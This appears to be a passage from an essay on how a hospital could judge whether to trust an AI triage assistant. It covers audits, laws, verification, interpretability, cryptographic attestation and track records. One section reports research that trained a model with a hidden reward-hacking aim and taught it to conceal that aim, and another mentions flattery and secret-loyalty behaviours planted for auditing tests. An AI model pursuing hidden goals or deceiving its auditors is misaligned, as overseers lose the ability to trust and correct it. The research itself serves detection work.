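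| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, any record or relevant employee | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Determined deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

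At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company tells her. She can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but she cannot tell whether staff do what the documents describe.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats some of the company's tests, which can reveal that it published only its best results, and she compares the audited model with the deployed one. But she still assumes that the parts she sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving her, so she would probably miss a secret training run.

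AAL-3 mostly removes that assumption. Auditors stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them, much as an evaluator embedded in the developer would. Someone other than the developer must pay them. A company could still defeat the audit by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others, so Brundage and colleagues would not expect a very suspicious party to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

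AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Several independent teams check one another's work, inspectors arrive unannounced, and employees can earn rewards for reporting computing power that the company has not accounted for. Technicians may also take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think that the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety. AAL-4 could still fail against an unforeseen evasion technique.

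The levels matter because the same pass can be strong evidence against one fault and almost no evidence against another. For example, if an AAL-2 audit passed 95% of careful developers, 30% of careless ones and 90% of those that set out to deceive the auditor, a careful developer would be about 3.2 times as likely to pass as a careless one, but only about 1.06 times as likely as a deceitful one. A pass should then reassure a hospital that worries about careless work, but not one that suspects fraud.

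In January 2026 only AAL-1 was available. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first examples of AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 perhaps during 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level is designed to catch a company that lies systematically, so for now the hospital would have to judge the developer's honesty by other means.

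### What laws require and companies have promised

Governments have begun to require outside examination of AI, but the measures differ in who examines it and what happens to a company that fails.

| Measure | Who is examined | By whom | Against what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers of the systems | Usually the developer itself, sometimes an accredited outside body | The Act's requirements | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
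| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | The Act's duties, which a code of practice spells out | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | An independent auditor, every year | The Illinois law, including its rules on safety frameworks | Fines, with a separate amount for repeat violations |
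| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | State bodies | Standards still to come, and a registration rule | Unregistered firms may not audit |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The companies' own controls | None |

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must carry out a *conformity assessment* before selling it, to show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. For most uses on that list, Article 43 lets developers do the assessment themselves, so once these duties apply, the hospital should ask who assessed its assistant. European medical device law may require assessment by a *notified body*, an accredited outside examiner. Brundage and colleagues write that, for high-risk products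 in general, such a body reviews the design, performs tests and reports on whether the manufacturer's declaration is correct.

The Act also covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Brundage and colleagues find that the accompanying code of practice fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and security, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier developers, do not cover those harms.

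California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that government bodies can then check the companies' claims. Illinois went further by requiring audits in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers, although New York City's Local Law 144 already required them for hiring algorithms. SB 315 exempts smaller companies through a revenue threshold, which is given in *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (MS Law Group, 2026).

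The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require audits to begin until a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing their results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Each developer writes its own safety framework, so much of the audit may consist of checking whether the company follows it. This could expose broken promises, but modest promises would be easier for a developer to keep.

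According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's new SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors, and the state's new AB 1405 creates a public register of them. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff testified at hearings on both bills. Registration should make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor with whom it has personal ties, though its value will depend on how strict the standards are.

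The only federal arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to control risks such as hacking by its own models and to have an internal team check those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether the controls work as intended, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it names no auditors, puts no agency in charge and sets no technical standards for the tests. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company's weak controls work as intended.

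The signatories accept that voluntary promises may not be enough. They agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the promises (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce their controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Each company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The accord sets no penalty for missing either date.

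## The case for technical properties

When a hospital relies on a developer's reputation or an auditor's report, it has to assume that the developer or auditor was honest. Advocates of technical evidence want to avoid that assumption. If a stranger claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check the claim by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the stranger. If a developer could supply evidence of this kind about its triage assistant, the hospital would not need to ask who paid the auditor or whether the developer still had a reputation to protect.

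Such evidence would be most valuable against a dishonest developer. An auditor working at AAL-2 would probably miss a well-hidden lie, and a company close to bankruptcy may no longer care about future customers. But the validity of a proof doesn't depend on the honesty of the developer who supplies it.

Evidence about real AI systems is rarely as conclusive as arithmetic. A hospital using such a system will often have only a measured error rate, which can show that the results are probably correct but not how the system reaches them. Some philosophers argue that this kind of evidence can be enough to justify trusting the system.

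### Reliable results from an opaque system

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that scientists can be justified in believing a computer simulation's results without checking every step. An engineer who understands the processor can justify every step of a program that prints two words on a screen, but a large simulation runs through more steps than a person could follow in a lifetime. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe hardly any of their simulations.

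Durán and Formanek's solution adapts *process reliabilism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. *Computational reliabilism* applies the theory to computers:

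If a person's belief that p results from a computation m, and m is reliable, then the belief is justified.

In the emergency department, p might be "this man needs a doctor at once" and m might be the triage assistant. The nurse can be justified in believing p without knowing how the assistant arrived at it.

Goldman's theory does not require her to know that the assistant is reliable. Durán and Formanek want more: anyone who calls a computation reliable must give reasons, and must be able to defend the methods behind those reasons. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. They name four sources of reasons:

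- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that a program solves its mathematical model correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build different models of the same thing and see whether they agree, as one team did with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers learn which methods have worked before and which have not.
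- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because an expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and explains why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that nobody could be justified in calling a man a criminal on this evidence. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with facial features such as the curve of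 the mouth.

He therefore wants evidence of technical performance, a sound connection with scientific knowledge, and acceptance after debate and testing by other researchers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds complementarity, meaning that a person and a system do better together than either does alone.

Durán also warns that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched the best judgment of local doctors. The triage hospital should therefore give more weight to a test on its own patients than to a better score from another country.

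Durán and Pozzi argue that opening the black box, which critics may consider safer, still eventually requires people to accept a tool because it has proved reliable, as computational reliabilism recommends. They point out that people usually open the box with a second program that explains the first, and the second program may itself be biased or mistaken. Using a third program to explain the second raises the same problem.

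Durán and Pozzi also discuss two objections to their view. One is that a system can count as reliable and still tell a patient with cancer that she is healthy. The other, which they call "the tyranny of the few", is that if researchers have only two or three indicators of reliability, each may have too much influence on the verdict.

The first objection exposes a real weakness in the definition. Durán and Pozzi call an algorithm reliable if it consistently gives scientifically valid results more often than not. A triage assistant that missed four heart attacks in ten might pass that test. The hospital can avoid the problem by setting its own threshold, such as the 98 in 100 in the contract described earlier. At that threshold, an emergency department that saw 500 heart attacks a year would still expect the assistant to miss ten, and the managers would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

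Computational reliabilism offers a good argument that an opaque system can deserve confidence, but the hospital must still rely on people's honesty. It learns about a method's history and other researchers' views from those researchers' reports, which may be wrong. To avoid that dependence, the hospital needs evidence it can check for itself.

### Wing's properties and the case for proof

In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing sets out what such evidence might cover. She begins with six properties people already want from computers: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she adds accuracy on new data, robustness to changes in the input, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical conduct in collecting data and using the system. Developers may have to give up some of one property to get more of another,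 and some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other.

Wing argues for *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system has a property in every case. Testing cannot do this. Suppose the triage assistant takes one of 100 ages, 200 pulse rates and 200 blood pressures, plus 40 symptoms that are each present or absent. That makes about 4.4 billion billion possible patients, and a computer that tested a million of them every second would need about 140,000 years. A proof covers all of them, and if the property does not hold, the attempt to prove it may produce a counterexample, a particular patient for whom the assistant goes wrong, which helps the developer correct the fault. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon already use formal verification on ordinary hardware and software.

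Logicians write the basic claim as

M ⊨ P

which means that the system M satisfies the property P. For a learned model, Wing adds the data, D:

D, M ⊨ P

Here D describes the data the model has to work on. D matters because no triage assistant could be accurate on every conceivable population. A proof of its accuracy would need assumptions about, for example, how common heart attacks are and how their symptoms vary between patients.

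Wing asks why anyone should believe D, the assumptions about future patients, since they may simply repeat those the developer made when building the model. She suggests checking them with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect. She also accepts that some properties, such as ethical conduct, may never have a mathematical definition, in which case nobody could prove them.

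Proof is the strictest kind of technical evidence, but developers can also offer other kinds.

| Evidence | What goes in | What someone checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A system, a property and assumptions about its surroundings | Whether every step of the proof is valid | The property holds in every case that the assumptions cover |
| Certified bound | A model, one input and random noise | How often the model gives each answer on noisy copies | No change smaller than the bound alters the answer |
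| Inspection of internals | A model's weights and its internal activity | Which internal patterns accompany or cause which behaviour | Evidence about the model's aims, but no guarantee |
| Cryptographic or hardware evidence | A fingerprint of a model, an input and an output | A mathematical proof or a chip's signature | This model produced this output |

### Proof

Guy Katz and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Reluplex* (2017), using 45 small neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and has 300 internal units. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

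Each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the researchers fix which units output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. With 300 units, there may be as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero units, so the program has to rule out huge groups of them at once. Katz and colleagues proved most of the ten properties they tried and found counterexamples to two.

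Researchers now compare their tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final test problems. The organisers of the 2026 edition still describe their aim as comparing tools for scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

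The competition's problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. It is far larger than the aircraft networks, but the property was much narrower, since the tools only had to show that small changes to particular images would not alter the classifier's answer. A large language model may have thousands of times as many parameters, and nobody knows how to write "never gives harmful advice" as a formula.

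In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof, which they called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

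In the emergency department, the world model might describe how often patients arrive, how fast a heart attack worsens and how many doctors are on duty. The specification might require that a heart-attack patient has less than a one in 10,000 chance of waiting more than ten minutes. The verifier would have to prove that the assistant's way of ordering the queue meets this requirement. If the world model was built for three doctors and one was off sick, the proof would no longer apply.

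Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it can be much easier, as with the factors of 8,051. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of a Lyapunov function, a quantity engineers use to show that a system is stable. The energy of a pendulum with friction is one such quantity. Because the energy keeps falling, engineers can show that the pendulum must come to rest without calculating every swing. For a complicated system, an AI could search for a suitable quantity, and a small, trusted program could check it. The hospital would then need to trust the checking program and the specification, but not the AI that found the proof.

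*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers turn what a model has learned into ordinary code and prove properties of that code. This will work better for skills that people can write down as a method, such as steering a rocket, than for skills they can't, such as recognising a family member.

The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out in 2024 to put guaranteed safety into practice. It aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in industries where safety matters, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general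 AI models had improved so fast that it no longer made sense to develop specialised ones for the programme. According to Ammann, who was directing the programme by May 2026, ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where proof has a better record. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on real machines, including a manned helicopter. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified it in 2009, it had only about 8,700 lines of C code, but the proof took about 200,000. AI may reduce that labour, and ARIA named a verified firewall as its leading candidate for a demonstration. A successful demonstration would be evidence about the software, but it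 would not show that the AI that helped verify it was safe.

The hospital could still ask the developer to put a short, hand-written rule around the neural network that assigns anyone with chest pain and very low blood pressure to the most urgent group, whatever the network proposes. An engineer could prove that the program always follows the rule. The proof would cover only the patients the rule describes, and a nurse would still have to enter their symptoms correctly.

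### A certified bound

Wing mentions an experiment in which added noise made a classifier call a harmless skin lesion malignant. A triage assistant that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, could make a similar error if a loose cable slightly altered the recording. *Randomized smoothing* can prove that small enough alterations will not change the assistant's answer.

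The method adds random noise on purpose. Suppose an ECG consists of 5,000 voltage readings. The hospital makes many copies of it and adds a different random amount to every reading, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It then runs the assistant on each copy and takes the most common answer as the result. Call the chance of that answer p_A and the chance of the next most common answer p_B. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the result stays the same for every change to the original ECG smaller than

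R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, about 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 millivolts and the assistant answers "heart attack" on 90% of the noisy copies and "no heart attack" on 10%. Then

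R = (0.5/2)(1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

If interference changes the original ECG by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance. The new cloud still overlaps the old one, so the assistant's answers cannot change completely. In the worst case, the leading answer's position on the bell curve falls by d/σ and the other answer's position rises by d/σ. At a distance of 0.64 millivolts, each moves by 1.28 and both end at zero, which means 50%. At any shorter distance, "heart attack" remains the more common answer.

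Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound of 0.64 millivolts covers a change of just under 0.64 millivolts in a single reading, or about 0.009 millivolts in each of the 5,000 readings. A larger σ gives a larger bound if p_A and p_B stay the same, but heavy noise may hide the signs of a heart attack. The hospital must also estimate p_A and p_B from a limited number of copies, so it can state the bound only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

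The guarantee is about stability, not correctness. If the assistant misses a heart attack in the original recording, it will also miss it in every recording close enough to the original. Wing also notes that the changes that matter in practice may not be small in this mathematical sense. A technician who swaps two electrodes can change thousands of readings by far more than the bound allows.

Randomized smoothing works on larger models than exact proof does, because it requires only the model's answers. The hospital could calculate the bound itself without seeing the weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, which gave the right answer with a bound of at least 0.5 for 49% of test images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022 by using a model with 552 million parameters to remove the noise and then one with 305 million to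 classify the image. Text is harder, because adding the word "not" to a patient's notes may reverse their meaning.

### Inspecting a model's internals

A model may behave well in every test and still have an aim that its developer did not intend. Researchers in *interpretability* look for such aims inside the model. They record its internal activity as it answers questions and often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second neural network that breaks this activity into many simpler patterns. They can find the texts that activate a pattern and guess what it represents, then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

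Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether this helps in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret aim. During training, developers often use *reward models*, programs that score a model's answers. The researchers wrote documents about invented flaws in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and trained their model to exploit some of them. The model learned to seek high scores even where this made its answers worse for users. It also exploited flaws that it had only read about. Further training taught it not to admit its aim.

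Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and questions designed to expose the aim. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find it.

This is good evidence that inside access can expose a planted aim. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the documents used to teach the model its aim. Only one team lacked inside access, so skill or luck may also explain part of the difference.

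*AuditBench* (Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison. The researchers built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They then had an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only questioned the model. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help the agent.

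Inspection has been used on larger systems than exact proof has. Anthropic inspected Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, before releasing it in 2025. But failing to find a hidden aim does not prove that there is none. A hospital also cannot do the inspection itself, so it would receive the evidence as part of an audit.

### Evidence of which model produced an answer

The hospital may have excellent evidence about one model but receive answers from another. A developer could let the hospital test an expensive version of the triage assistant, then switch to a cheaper one at night to save computing costs. Ammann similarly points out that a proof is useful to outsiders only if they have good reason to think it applies to the system they are dealing with.

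Cryptography offers a solution. The developer first publishes a *hash* of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from its weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different model with the same hash. For each answer, the developer can produce a *proof of inference*, which shows that the model with the published hash gave that answer for a given input. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the hospital can check it without learning anything about the weights.

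Such proofs use polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The developer's computer turns the model's calculation into polynomials that match only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 values of x. If the checking program picks x at random from a billion billion values, a false calculation has at most one chance in a million billion of passing. The hospital can therefore check a very long calculation at a few random points.

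In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues proved that answers came from specific language models with 13 billion parameters. Each proof took up to 15 minutes and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A patient with chest pain cannot wait 15 minutes, but the hospital could request proofs afterwards for 100 of the month's answers, chosen at random. If the developer had used the wrong model for 5% of patients, the chance of catching at least one of those answers would be over 99%.

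Specialised chips offer a faster method called *hardware attestation*. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the developer loads the assistant, the protected system calculates a hash of the software, and also of the weights if the developer has set it up to do so. The chip signs the result with its key. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the hash of the version it tested.

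In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured how much the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slows down language models. Their models had up to 70 billion parameters, and the slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests. Attestation is therefore quick enough for an emergency department, but the hospital has to trust Nvidia and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key. A proof of inference avoids that assumption but takes much more computation.

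With either method, the hospital could test the assistant on records of its own past patients, record the model's hash and reject any answer that came from a different model. It would no longer need the developer's word that the version in use was the one it had tested. It would still need some reason to think that future patients will resemble those in its records.

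## Whether a record survives the replacement of the model that earned it

A hospital that records the hash of its triage assistant will notice when the developer installs a new model. The sales brochure may still advertise three years without a serious complaint, even if five models have run under the same name in that time and the newest has been in use for only a few weeks. Earlier models would then have earned most of that record. How much it should count for the newest model depends on how much evidence a record needs and how closely each model resembles the one before it.

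### How many clean uses a record needs

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, one can ask which p would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

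p ≈ 3/n

If a model has been used n times without a failure, its users can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Users need about 300,000 uses of the same version without a failure to show, at that confidence, that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If one use fails, they need about 474,000 in total.

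Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse than they were. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If engineers changed the software in the sixth year, they would have to decide whether the earlier miles still counted.

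For the triage assistant, suppose each hospital sees 150 emergency patients a day:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | One hospital | 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 20 days | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5.5 years | 10 days |

The table makes the assistant look better than it should, because most of those patients have sprains and coughs. The contract described earlier required the assistant to place at least 98 in 100 heart-attack patients in the most urgent group. To be 95% confident of that from a clean record, the hospital needs about 150 heart-attack patients in a row without a miss, which takes more than three months at 500 heart attacks a year. Even a good assistant that misses only 1% of heart attacks has about a 22% chance of getting through 150 of them without a miss.

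### Seven weeks at the top

Few models stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for three months. The index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests. GPT-4 led it for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

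In seven weeks the hospital would see about 67 heart attacks. Even if the assistant caught every one, the managers could be 95% confident only that its miss rate was below about 4.4%, more than twice the limit in the contract.

This comparison slightly understates the value of reputation. A cautious hospital can keep using a model that has lost first place for as long as the developer supplies it. The seven-week figure also measures how quickly rivals overtake one another, and any one company may update its product faster or slower than that. Still, a developer in such a race has strong reasons to move its customers to new models, and a hospital that refuses will eventually be using software that nobody maintains.

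A defender of reputation can also object to restarting the count at every update. The new model usually comes from the same company and from similar data and methods, so the old one's record should be worth something. That seems right, but the hospital then has to estimate how often this developer's updates make things worse, and each update is one observation, however many patients it serves. After ten updates without trouble, the hospital can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of updates cause trouble. (This figure uses the exact formula because the shortcut 3/n, which gives 30%, is less accurate with so few observations.) It also assumes that the eleventh update is much like the first ten, although developers advertise their new models as different from the old ones.

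### What mass use can and cannot count

A general-purpose chatbot has many more users than a triage assistant. If it answers 100 million requests a day, it passes 300,000 in under five minutes. On this view, fast replacement hardly matters, because every new model can earn its own record within hours. Events have sometimes supported this view. For example, users exposed the flattery of the GPT-4o update within days of its release.

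The calculation, however, assumes that somebody notices every failure. Suppose users recognise only a fraction d of them. A clean record then shows that the rate of *recognised* failures, p × d, is below 3/n, so the bound on the true failure rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If users notice one failure in ten, they need 3 million uses without noticing a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If they notice none, no number of uses is enough. Users could see the GPT-4o update's flattery on their screens, but a hospital may never learn what happened to a patient it sent home.

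Delay causes a similar difficulty. If patients wrongly sent home typically come back after three weeks, and the model is seven weeks old, the hospital can learn almost nothing yet from the last three weeks of use. Most of the 100 million requests are also about other things, such as recipes, and provide no evidence about how the model treats an 80-year-old with nausea and no chest pain.

### Changes under an unchanged name

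A hospital using an AI system may not know when to start a new record for it, because developers have often changed a product without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as random guessing, since half the numbers were prime. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

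Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that a change in behaviour need not be a loss of ability. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the change would still be a problem for a hospital whose own software stops working when the format of the assistant's output changes.

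Those results came from only two dates. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day to track smaller changes. The models in both studies are no longer current, but a more recent case shows that a product can get worse even when nobody intends to change the model.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail how three server faults made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong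 kind of server. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same place, so some people got many bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, an error in the compiler that translates code for the chips, could make the system discard the most likely next word. A fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed either fault, because both lay in the software that ran the models.

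The first fault lasted a month, even though Claude's millions of users provided plenty of observations. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual complaints and began to investigate only late in the month. Its tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

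Users' complaints did eventually lead Anthropic to the faults, which supports the case for reputation. On 9 September the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted an early notice in which Anthropic said only that the trouble had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. When Anthropic published its full account, Willison welcomed the detail but thought the company's reputation for reliable service had taken "a notable hit".

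### Rankings that developers could shape

A hospital with no experience of a new model might consult a public ranking, which can collect thousands of opinions in days. In 2025 the best known was Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a *Bradley–Terry model* to the votes, which gives each AI model a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other, and a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of their contests.

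In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They used public data, records from their own submissions and contests they collected from the site. They found a few companies had tested many unreleased versions at once and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

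Every score contains some luck, so a company that picks its highest score selects for luck as well as quality. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a 95% margin of error of 21 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

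LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. It said that a policy it had published in March 2024 allowed any provider to test several versions. It also rejected a simulation in the study that suggested gains of 100 points, because the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

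LMArena is right about the simulation, and an 11-point advantage would mean winning fewer than 52% of contests. But the overlap between the identical copies doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that submits many versions and keeps the best is exploiting noise. Willison complained that the operators' first replies had skipped this point. In their longer reply, they accepted a partial remedy. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, they will mark its score as provisional until the released model has 2,000 new votes.

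New votes can correct a model's lucky score only while the model is still entered in contests. Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly almost stopped entering 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Luck may also be a smaller problem than tailoring models to the Arena. A company can use private tests to find the version that Arena voters like most, which may not work best elsewhere. It can also train on the voters' requests. Singh and colleagues trained one model with no Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On a related test, ArenaHard, the first had a win rate of 23.5% and the second 49.9%, but the second did little better on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result does not show that the same training would work on the Arena itself.

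Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking, and LMArena's reputation depends on people trusting its ranking.

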